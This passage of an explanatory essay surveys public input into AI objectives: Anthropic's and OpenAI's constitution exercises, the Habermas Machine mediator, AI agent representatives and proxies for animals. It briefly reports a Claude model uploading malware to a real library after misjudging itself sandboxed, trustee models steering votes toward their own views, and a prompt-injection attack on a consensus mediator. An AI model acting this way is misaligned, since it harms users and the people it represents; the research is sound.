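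The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the results are weak evidence of how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions for models, noted that researchers had not yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The comparison also used only one model per constitution, so a repeat might find somewhat different gaps.

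Participants wrote and voted on statements without discussing them with each other or seeing how a model would act on their principles. Huang and colleagues suggest adding both. People who vote on one-line statements mostly don't hear each other's reasons, so the exercise was closer to preference elicitation with a careful aggregation rule than to "deliberation", the term Anthropic's post uses. Still, the public supplied much of the text of an objective, which very few of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed had allowed.

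Anthropic published the finished text in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), so participants could look it up. The published accounts do not describe the organisers taking the text back to participants, letting them try the model or asking them whether the rewording had kept their meaning.

### What Anthropic did next

The exercise had one small effect on a product. Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from the public constitution and added it to Claude's constitution when it released the Claude 3 models in 2024.

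Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as the company's vision for Claude, with the reasons behind it. The text is 84 pages long, and more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Another reviewer, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out that Anthropic openly says its document is not a constitution in the legal sense, which would have to come from the people it governs.

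Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion covered how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. In several internal tests, Claude misbehaved markedly less often when it had the tool. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

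The talks quickly led to an experiment, which is more than many public consultations achieve. But Anthropic says only that the conversations might inform the constitution, so they count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. They also can't replace a public sample, because Anthropic chose the guests for their learning, and a theologian may know nothing about how a benefits office uses a chatbot.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a much larger exercise with a looser question. The company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers may help a company decide which products to build, but they are little help in deciding how cautious Claude should be. Because the company asked only Claude users, it also missed others whose employers or landlords use AI on them.

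Even a constitution written by the public would matter only as far as the model followed it. At the Harvard event where Zittrain spoke, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he couldn't claim that Claude follows the constitution all the time. In one case, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library.

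### OpenAI compares public judgements with its rules

OpenAI's version of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people what they thought of specific answers, without asking them to read the document. The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

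Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts to which reasonable people might want different responses. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, scored some criteria OpenAI had written and added their own. Judging examples is easier than drafting principles, as the mental health experts in OpenAI's earlier workshops had found. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

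To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had a language model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same four responses based on the Spec. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

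The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and it says this probably influences how the model interprets the rules. The model's rankings might therefore match people's because it has learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the two explanations. The rules are also vague enough that a different model could apply them differently.

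OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' views. In the automated method, a language model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and used the Model Spec Ranker to check whether the wording improved agreement with people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adds that a person can't read every response if the number of participants grows.

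Some proposals clarified points that the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left open. Others would have changed the principles. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, left some for later work and set others aside on principle or because they weren't practical. They were less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which limit what developers and users can ask the model to do.

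The participants had not considered the reasons for refusing. In OpenAI's example of political persuasion, reviewers asked whether a more permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a large scale, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. A person who ranks four answers to a single request has no reason to think about the effects of somebody sending a million such requests. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

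These are good reasons not to adopt the rankings automatically, and even better reasons to hold a second round. OpenAI could have told participants about the risk of mass persuasion and asked whether they still wanted the change. Some might have dropped the request and others proposed a safeguard. Instead, the company treated the missing information as grounds for making the decision itself. It also didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and admits that it may have misread what they meant.

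The survey's participants did not deliberate, since they gave their reasons to OpenAI and never to one another. OpenAI calls the survey an early experiment and says future methods should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

### The Model Spec in 2026

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) lists collective alignment as one of the ways OpenAI gathers public feedback, but doesn't report another round of it. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and staff from different parts of the company approve the final version. People outside the company can send feedback or criticise the Spec in public. OpenAI says such feedback has led to many changes since the first release in 2024.

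The Spec has features that would suit repeated public rounds. The company publishes the text and has released a set of tests that check models against as many of its statements as possible. Participants could compare a rule with the models' actual behaviour, which Anthropic's participants in 2023 could not do. The Spec also separates a few hard rules from a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. A panel could start with the defaults, where a mistake would be easier to correct.

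OpenAI also argues, much as Rittel and Webber do, that there is often no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle which values to trade away. This is its reply to people who expect a clever enough model to work out the right behaviour from a short instruction to be helpful and safe. If OpenAI is right, its own expertise isn't enough to decide which values to trade away either.

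The Spec's opening section sets out three goals for the company: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. OpenAI uses these goals to settle ambiguities in the rest of the text. The 2025 participants ranked answers but never discussed the goals, so they could influence the criteria for a good answer but could not question the Spec's purpose.

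### Forums where participants talk to each other

Meta has taken part in exercises that include discussion. In October 2023, the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum followed the Deliberative Poll format, and participants answered the same questionnaire at the start and the end. After the discussions, most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to act like humans as long as users knew they were dealing with a machine.

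Discussion is good at producing conditions like that, which show what would make a disputed feature acceptable. But a Deliberative Poll ends with the second questionnaire, so participants don't get to see a chatbot built to follow their answers and say whether it is what they meant. The organisers also decide what the questionnaire asks, which gives them much of the control over how the problem is defined.

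In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a similar forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. An industry-wide forum spreads the cost and makes it harder for one company to choose only convenient questions. It could also make it less clear who has to act on the answers, unless each company says in advance what it will do with them.

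After its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project started Global Dialogues, which repeatedly asks roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries for their views on AI. Repeating the questions can show how opinion is shifting, and the international sample fixes one weakness of the 2023 exercise. The dialogues don't amount to repeated deliberation unless the same people learn what a developer did with their earlier answers and can respond.

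### Why companies rarely come back with a second draft

For *Going Public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees generally thought that participation could make AI better for society. They also said that it was expensive and that the people working on it were scattered around their companies, and they worried about exploiting participants. Companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. General-purpose models made participation harder still, because it's hard to decide whom to invite or what to ask them when a model has no clear use. Groves and colleagues conclude that the resulting efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the laboratories.

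The later exercises fit this description fairly well, though they were more open than the interviews suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI gave participants no decision to make, but both released data from their participants and wrote frankly about what had gone wrong.

Speed is one of the three main defences of this in developers' accounts. OpenAI tries to keep the Model Spec between zero and three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so a citizens' panel that takes half a year to recruit and brief would always be discussing an old version. This is a fair objection to asking the public about every edit, but it is much weaker for questions that stay open for years, such as how a model should handle political persuasion.

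OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of rankings to test its proposals automatically, more than the staff who know what the Spec is supposed to mean could produce, so it used a language model instead. It worries that so much automation may make the process harder to understand and therefore less legitimate. The final proposals, however, were a list of changes to the text, which the thousand people OpenAI had already recruited could have read.

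The third defence is that the work requires expertise. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained its models without close help from the people who had invented the method, and OpenAI says that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in mind. So the public can't do this work alone. But participants can read a model's answers and say that it has misunderstood what they meant, even if they don't know how to train one.

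Since these exercises leave the final decision with the developer, a company can drop public input when it becomes slow or awkward. In 2026, Frazier proposed shifting some of that power to a customer by having a citizens' council select the constitutions for the AI models that the US federal government buys. Unlike any survey so far, the council would give developers that want the government's business a commercial reason to care about its views.

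If the council's members could only choose among texts that developers had already written, they would be as limited as the San Francisco parents were by their ranking form. They would need to be able to send a text back with objections, see how a model behaves under the revised version, and reject every option if none was good enough. Some members would also have to stay on from one purchase to the next, or nobody on the council would know whether a developer had done what the last council asked.

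## Controlled experiments with AI as mediator or representative

Repeated public consultation can produce an objective that people are happy with but take far too long. In the early 2000s, people in the United States questioned whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were fair to older people and urgent cases. The rules considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Over 20 years, many rounds of feedback led to an algorithm that weighs ten factors and that doctors and patient groups widely praised. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to explain why they want AI to help groups deliberate faster.

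Researchers have tested language models as mediators, which read what people write and draft text that they might all accept, and as representatives, which take part in a discussion in somebody's place. Several of the studies randomly varied what people or models did, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the case studies and company exercises.

### A mediator that drafts and redrafts

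Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a mediator built from language models and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five spent an hour on three questions without talking to each other directly. Each question took about 15 minutes and went as follows.

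1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
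6. The program uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which participants also rank.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The first model may write several nearly identical drafts, so the researchers picked a voting rule under which near-copies of a statement can't split its support. The Borda count used in the food-rescue project lacks this protection. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers could change the rule to give minorities more weight. Whoever chooses the rule is therefore deciding whose views count, and in these experiments the researchers chose it.

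The questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. None concerned the objective of an AI system, and participants could not replace a question they thought was the wrong one. The experiments are still relevant because a group that writes principles for a model also needs someone to turn conflicting comments into a draft.

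### Did the second draft help?

To compare the program with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the program's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs. The program took seconds to write a statement, while people took minutes.

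The program's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the program's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

The results on revision are more relevant to repeated deliberation. Across three sets of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. People might like a draft more once they have put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the program that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. None of the case studies isolates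 the effect of feedback this well.

Participants also ended up somewhat less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, and this score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, going from three against two to four against one raises the score from 20 to 60, so the average rise is what you would see if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. In the first set of participants, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

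Reading and rating other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. Another 372 people did so without a mediator, and their agreement score stayed about the same. But opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the program's, in an analysis that Tessler and colleagues describe as exploratory. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation, whether a person or a program does it.

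### What happened to minority views

A mediator could easily produce agreement by writing down what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question. They then estimated how much weight the statements gave each side:

statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

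In the first statements, the minority's average weight (w) was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group, 29%. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, that weight puts the statement at 0.71. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement to 0.64. The researchers think the first statement appealed to the majority, so most of the pressure to change it came from the minority.

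In Bauer and Haret's model, hearing only from the minority could lead a group to the worse option. The Habermas Machine partly protects against this, because everyone writes their opinion, usually with reasons, before anyone knows which side is larger. The experiments couldn't show whether groups reached better decisions, since questions like the voting age have no agreed right answer.

Giving minorities extra weight in the text didn't stop opinion from moving towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

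The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly in 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met three times, without expert witnesses or a fact-finding stage. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but the assembly had no comparison groups that met without the program.

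### Agreement as a target, and how to manipulate it

Some critics object to training a mediator to win approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy when they deliberate, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Other critics worry that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. Both groups worry that people may endorse a statement without being able to trace how the program used their contribution or change how it represented them.

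Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. This reasonably answers the charge of false unanimity, and the outside panel's ratings are evidence against the suspicion that the program did better by being vague. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about tracing, because participants could object to a statement once but couldn't see which of their sentences had shaped it.

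A mediator that reads free text can also be attacked through that text. In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction to the model in ordinary input, for example by ending an opinion with an order to ignore everyone else's. *Reasoning Enhances Robustness to Prompt Injection in LLM-Based Consensus*, a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulates such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. It examines how their power to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus varies with the balance of opinion in the group and the rhetorical style of the attack. The balance of opinion matters because an organiser can't fix it in advance, and the same malicious comment might do little in one group but change the result in another.

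Gudiño-Rosero also tested a defence that detects injections, converts opinions into a structured form and trains the model to resist manipulation. The Habermas Machine's procedure has a simpler safeguard, in which people themselves rank the statements and can vote down a distorted one. This only works if at least one of the statements they see is sound.

### Sending an agent instead

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that even with a very fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many discussions they can join. It therefore makes the case for AI representatives, where a person explains their views to an AI agent that then argues for them.

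An agent that represents someone first has to know what that person would want. In another part of the dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics, so the models captured some of the ways people depart from their party. But predicting a choice between two listed policies is easier than arguing for someone in a discussion, where others may raise points that person has never considered.

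In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that argue with each other. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins a text discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. A separate Policy Writer model redrafts the policy as the discussion goes on.

The researchers first asked agents representing simulated people, or personas, to write rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. The representatives agreed so quickly that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible point. Of the final policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action, but only 35 protected agents from being penalised for reporting a problem. General rules gave the participants little to disagree about, as did many of the statements in Anthropic's public exercise.

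### Dividing a budget

The researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that an agent could only get more money for one by taking it from another. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent to use people's data, limiting government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, and letting people own their data and be paid for it. Suppose one persona's preferred budget and the group's final budget looked like this.

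| Priority | Persona's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Limits on surveillance | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Less data collection | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Ownership | 10% | 25% | 15 |

The differences add up to 30. Every percentage point that moves between priorities appears twice in this total, once where it was lost and once where it was gained, so the researchers halve it and subtract the result from 100:

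similarity = 100 − 30 ÷ 2 = 85

A score of 100 means the persona got exactly the budget it wanted, and 0 means the two budgets had no spending in common. High scores are easy to get, since this persona would still have scored 80 if the group had ignored everyone and split the money equally.

The researchers ran 5,947 deliberations and randomly varied the agents' instructions, their speaking order and the language model each one used. An agent moved the budget closer to its persona's wishes if it wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated its preferences as numbers or spoke later in each round. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so in a real process people with a better model might get more of what they want.

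A second run of 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects were. Personas scored 75.0 on average for their own group's budget and 68.8 for budgets from groups they weren't in, so being represented raised the score by about 6.2 points. The score also rose by 0.36 points for every ten extra words per message, and by 0.34 for each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness. If both effects are linear, going from 5-word to 100-word messages would add about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting would add about 3.1. Each of these gains would be about half the gain from being represented.

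Stating the persona's preferences in numbers added 2.5 points. Exaggerating those preferences worked less well than stating them accurately in the main experiment, and no better in the Gemini run. This is reassuring because people often have a reason to overstate what they want.

An organiser could fix some of this by limiting message length. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of chances to speak, which it could use at any point in the discussion, but they haven't tested this. Stubbornness is harder to regulate because some people do hold firmer views, and an agent that gives way easily would represent them badly. But if everyone learns that uncooperative agents get more, they may all ask for one.

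### How 746 people felt about being represented

Anthis and colleagues then tested the process with real people. They published their hypotheses and plans in advance and recruited online participants who matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. The analysis covers 746 people, who each tried three processes in random order, on topics such as deepfakes, education and cybersecurity.

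- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
- With an agent representative, an AI agent interviewed the person and then debated for them.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four simulated ones.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, the agent representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on satisfaction and 82% on fairness. The agents and direct discussion didn't differ significantly on fairness.

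The study measured satisfaction in three ways, and the 68% figure matches the measure most favourable to the agents. The table gives each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be compared. The percentages for the other two measures follow from the published effect sizes.

| Measure | Agent representative | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
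|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Direct discussion is also an odd standard to measure agents against, because participants in it talked only with AI agents, which some found hard to keep up with. A discussion with other people might have been much more satisfying, or more unpleasant. When the researchers asked people to imagine one, about half said they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

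Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, but they still preferred taking part themselves. The gap in satisfaction stayed almost the same after the researchers adjusted for people's ratings of their agent's accuracy, so a more accurate agent may not be enough to close it. One participant complained of having no agency despite the interview, and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, which adds to the pressure on developers to build stubborn agents.

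People also revised their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Part of each change may be ordinary inconsistency, because no control group filled in the budget twice without either process in between. The extra 1.5 points after direct discussion are better evidence that taking part changes people's minds, though the effect is small.

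This study comes closer to AI objectives than the Habermas Machine experiments, since the budgets were for AI safety priorities. But the researchers had written the four priorities, so participants could only set weights. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where a company or government can't share confidential information with the public. This might be useful to an AI developer, but the people represented couldn't then check the arguments their agents had received or made.

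### Should the agent copy people or judge for them?

The agents in that study mostly acted as delegates, arguing for what their person had said in the interview. A model could also act as a trustee and decide what would be good for the person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using 100 simulated American voters and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

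As a delegate, the model read a voter's biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well each possible vote would serve the person. In one version of the test, it gave separate scores for the short and the long term, and the researchers combined them:

total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

For example, suppose the model scores a Yes vote at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a No vote at 60 and 50. If α is 0.8, Yes totals 40 and No totals 58, so the trustee votes No. If α is 0.2, Yes totals 70 and No totals 52, so it votes Yes. The two options tie when α is 0.5. Whoever sets α can therefore reverse the vote without changing any of the model's estimates about the person.

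The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy. On contested questions, such as immigration and universal healthcare, models voted much closer to their own opinions as trustees focused on the long term than as delegates. GPT-4o's agreement with its own position rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee. Averaged over all four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change varied widely across groups.

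| Simulated voters | Delegate's votes matching the model's own view | Trustee's votes matching the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees usually moved closer to the experts. Fulay and colleagues present this as a possible benefit. But the models' own opinions also matched the experts' on all of these policies, so the shift could reflect good judgement or the same drift towards the model's own view seen on the contested questions. To tell which, the researchers would need topics on which a model initially disagrees with the experts.

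The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether a delegate had represented them correctly or a trustee had served them well. But the experiment does show that when a model is asked to consider people's long-term interests, its developer's choices can influence the votes it casts for them. Fulay and colleagues want any system that works this way to tell its users. That seems the minimum it should do, because people who know their agent is a trustee can at least object to its judgement.

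### Reading alone, arguing together

People who want to speak for themselves need to understand the AI system first. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) examined how people with little technical knowledge learn about a public AI system, alone and in groups. The system was an algorithm that Austria's employment service had commissioned to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The agency put it on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy, and never used it on real cases.

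The study had 43 participants. Twelve took part alone and the rest in eight groups of three to five, two of which were made up of people such a system would affect. Participants could choose from 36 short explanations of the algorithm's data, workings, use and context to help them solve four tasks. They then decided whether the agency should deploy the system. Unlike the projects in Delgado and colleagues' review, the study let people reject the AI system altogether, although the decision was hypothetical.

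People working alone read the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to. Groups built a shared understanding and used the explanations to find arguments for and against the system. This was a small interview study, and group sessions ran for up to two hours while individual ones ran for one, so its results don't show exactly how much difference a group makes. They do suggest a sensible order for a round, in which people first study the system alone and then meet to argue about it. The Habermas Machine and the agent experiments also collect each person's views before the group can influence them.

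### Does it matter who does the thinking?

A tool that spares people the work of deliberating may also deprive them of its benefits. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that weakens without use. They list seven deliberative abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and taking in what others have been through.

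For each ability, they separate AI that does the work for people from AI that helps them do it. The first group includes agents that exchange arguments in participants' place and programs that generate a consensus without people encountering each other. The second would include a program that pointed out a strong objection the group had ignored. The Habermas Machine is a mixed case because participants have to put their own views into words and criticise a draft, but never have to answer another person face to face.

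Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that decisions are stronger when the process builds people's abilities, but they leave measuring the effect of different designs to future work. None of the experiments above tested participants' ability to deliberate before and after using AI, so the claim that these tools weaken it is plausible but unproven.

Defenders of agents can reply that people who don't have time to attend meetings get no practice at deliberating from them. Without an agent, they may have no influence at all. This argument is stronger for the fiftieth consultation of the year than for the first. If a city's residents always sent agents, they would have few occasions to learn how to argue with each other.

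AI can also make it easier for people to speak for themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a project that simplifies official language for older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Simplifying the language lets more people join a discussion and still do their own reasoning.

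*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same. A developer worried about a mediator steering opinions might prefer a tool like this, but it won't produce a draft.

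Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue for keeping language models away from formal democratic decisions. They think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result is just as good. They also argue that people who are unequal and deeply disagree need fair and transparent decision procedures. They would instead use the models to strengthen informal public life, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Anthis and colleagues' participants preferred to take part themselves, which fits the first argument, though enjoying participation doesn't prove that it is valuable in itself.

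Some people will also refuse to join. Sharoff reports a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what an AI mediator writes, so some might change their minds after trying one. Many participants in the agent study, who had tried the AI, rated it as fair. But they had volunteered for online research, and those who already used or liked AI were more satisfied. In a deliberation about what an AI system should be allowed to do, a process that puts off sceptics will lose many of the people most likely to object. An organiser could offer a human facilitator as an alternative and check whether the groups reach different conclusions.

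### A second visit and a working system

None of these experiments brought the same people back to revise an earlier decision. The 200 members of the UK assembly met three times, but they discussed three new questions each time. In the agent study, people went through each process once. The Habermas Machine could take any number of rounds of critique, but its experiments stopped after one, when the minority's weight had risen from 0.29 to 0.36. With a third draft, the majority might push back, the text might stop changing, or participants might get tired of the exercise and approve whatever they were shown.

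No one saw a system act on what the group had decided, either. The participants judged statements and budgets, and a model trained on a statement they liked could still behave in ways they didn't expect. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment that withheld critiques from the mediator. They could ask a group to criticise a model's behaviour, then train two new versions, one with the group's objections and one without. If the group preferred the version trained with their objections, without knowing which was which, the second round would have improved the system as well as the text.

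## What changes when the affected party cannot deliberate

The experiments with AI mediators and agents relied on people who could read a draft and explain what was wrong with it. Many of the parties an AI system affects can't do this. The council's repair program affects babies, tenants with dementia, people who will live in the homes decades from now and any animals in the roofs. Someone has to act as their proxy. The proxy also has to notice when a representative has got something wrong, which the person represented would normally do.

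### Who can't take part, and who has been left out

Animals and ecosystems can never join a discussion. Infants and future people can't join one yet, and people with advanced dementia no longer can.

Many children and disabled adults can deliberate if organisers give them support, such as plain language, extra time or a helper they trust. An eleven-year-old can tell the council that she is scared of the unlit stairs, and giving her a proxy instead would exclude her. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. He thinks leaving children out may not matter hugely if their parents have a say, because parents invest so much in their children's success. But parents who represent a child's need for safety well may still misrepresent her opinions. Young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender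 people, for example, so an AI that learned only from adults could end up with different values.

Pantry staff represented the people who ate the food in the Pittsburgh study, but those people could have taken part too. Organisers can often find the people affected and explain what they need to know.

In notes written for Lancaster University in 2005, John O'Neill recalls that people once used the idea of representation by proxy to justify husbands speaking for their wives and masters for their servants. He answers that anyone who can speak for themselves should. Having an adult speak for an infant is imperfect, but it doesn't deny the infant a voice she could have used.

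An AI system could be able to deliberate but lack the standing to take part. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. She eventually thinks coherently and could presumably object to how the company treats her, but most people ignore or reject the idea that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible probability of having interests of its own.

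Even if the company wanted to consult Emma, it would have a problem it doesn't have with tenants, because modifying her goals is one of the safety techniques in the scenario. By changing what she wants, the company could also change her answer. Any invitation to deliberate would need a rule against modifying her goals first.

Technology might also let people hear from some animals. Chwalisz (2024), in *Governing with the more-than-human world*, credits the Cetacean Translation Initiative with enabling people to listen to and translate sperm whale communication. But this is still far from being able to ask whales about a decision, such as where to put a shipping route, and get an answer.

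### A round with bats in the roof

Suppose bats roost in some of the council's roofs. They get in through gaps under the tiles, and in summer the females gather there to raise young that can't yet fly. A roofer who seals the gaps in June will trap the bats inside. The repair program ranks leaking roofs by the severity of the leak and the cost of the repair, so it gives the bats no weight, although nobody decided that they don't matter.

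Tenants can do at least five things in a round that the bats can't.

| What a tenant can do | What can partly replace it for the bats | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | An ecologist surveys the roofs and reports where and when the bats breed | Problems that nobody thought to look for |
| Give reasons | Welfare measures, such as how many young survive the summer | How much a loss matters compared with a tenant's |
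| Object to a draft | A guardian with the power to block a repair | Objections that don't occur to the guardian |
| Consent | Nothing | The bats' agreement |
| Dismiss a bad representative | An outside review after the repair, with the power to replace the guardian | The bats' own verdict |

The bats cannot state an objection, so their behaviour is the best substitute. If the council leaves gaps for bats in a few repaired roofs and the bats stop using those roofs, the repairs have probably gone wrong. But Baum warns that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer what an animal values from its behaviour or from brain scans. Behaviour also shows only choices among the available options, as the school rankings in San Francisco did. Bats that crowd into a draughty roof may be there only because the other roofs are worse.

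These rounds are also slow. Tenants can compare two versions of a formula in an evening, but the council has to wait until the next summer to see whether the bats come back. A later round can't restore the young that a colony has lost, so the first trial should cover only a few roofs.

Suppose the tenants agree to count harm to the bats and change the formula to:

score = severity − 0.5 × cost − b × harm to bats

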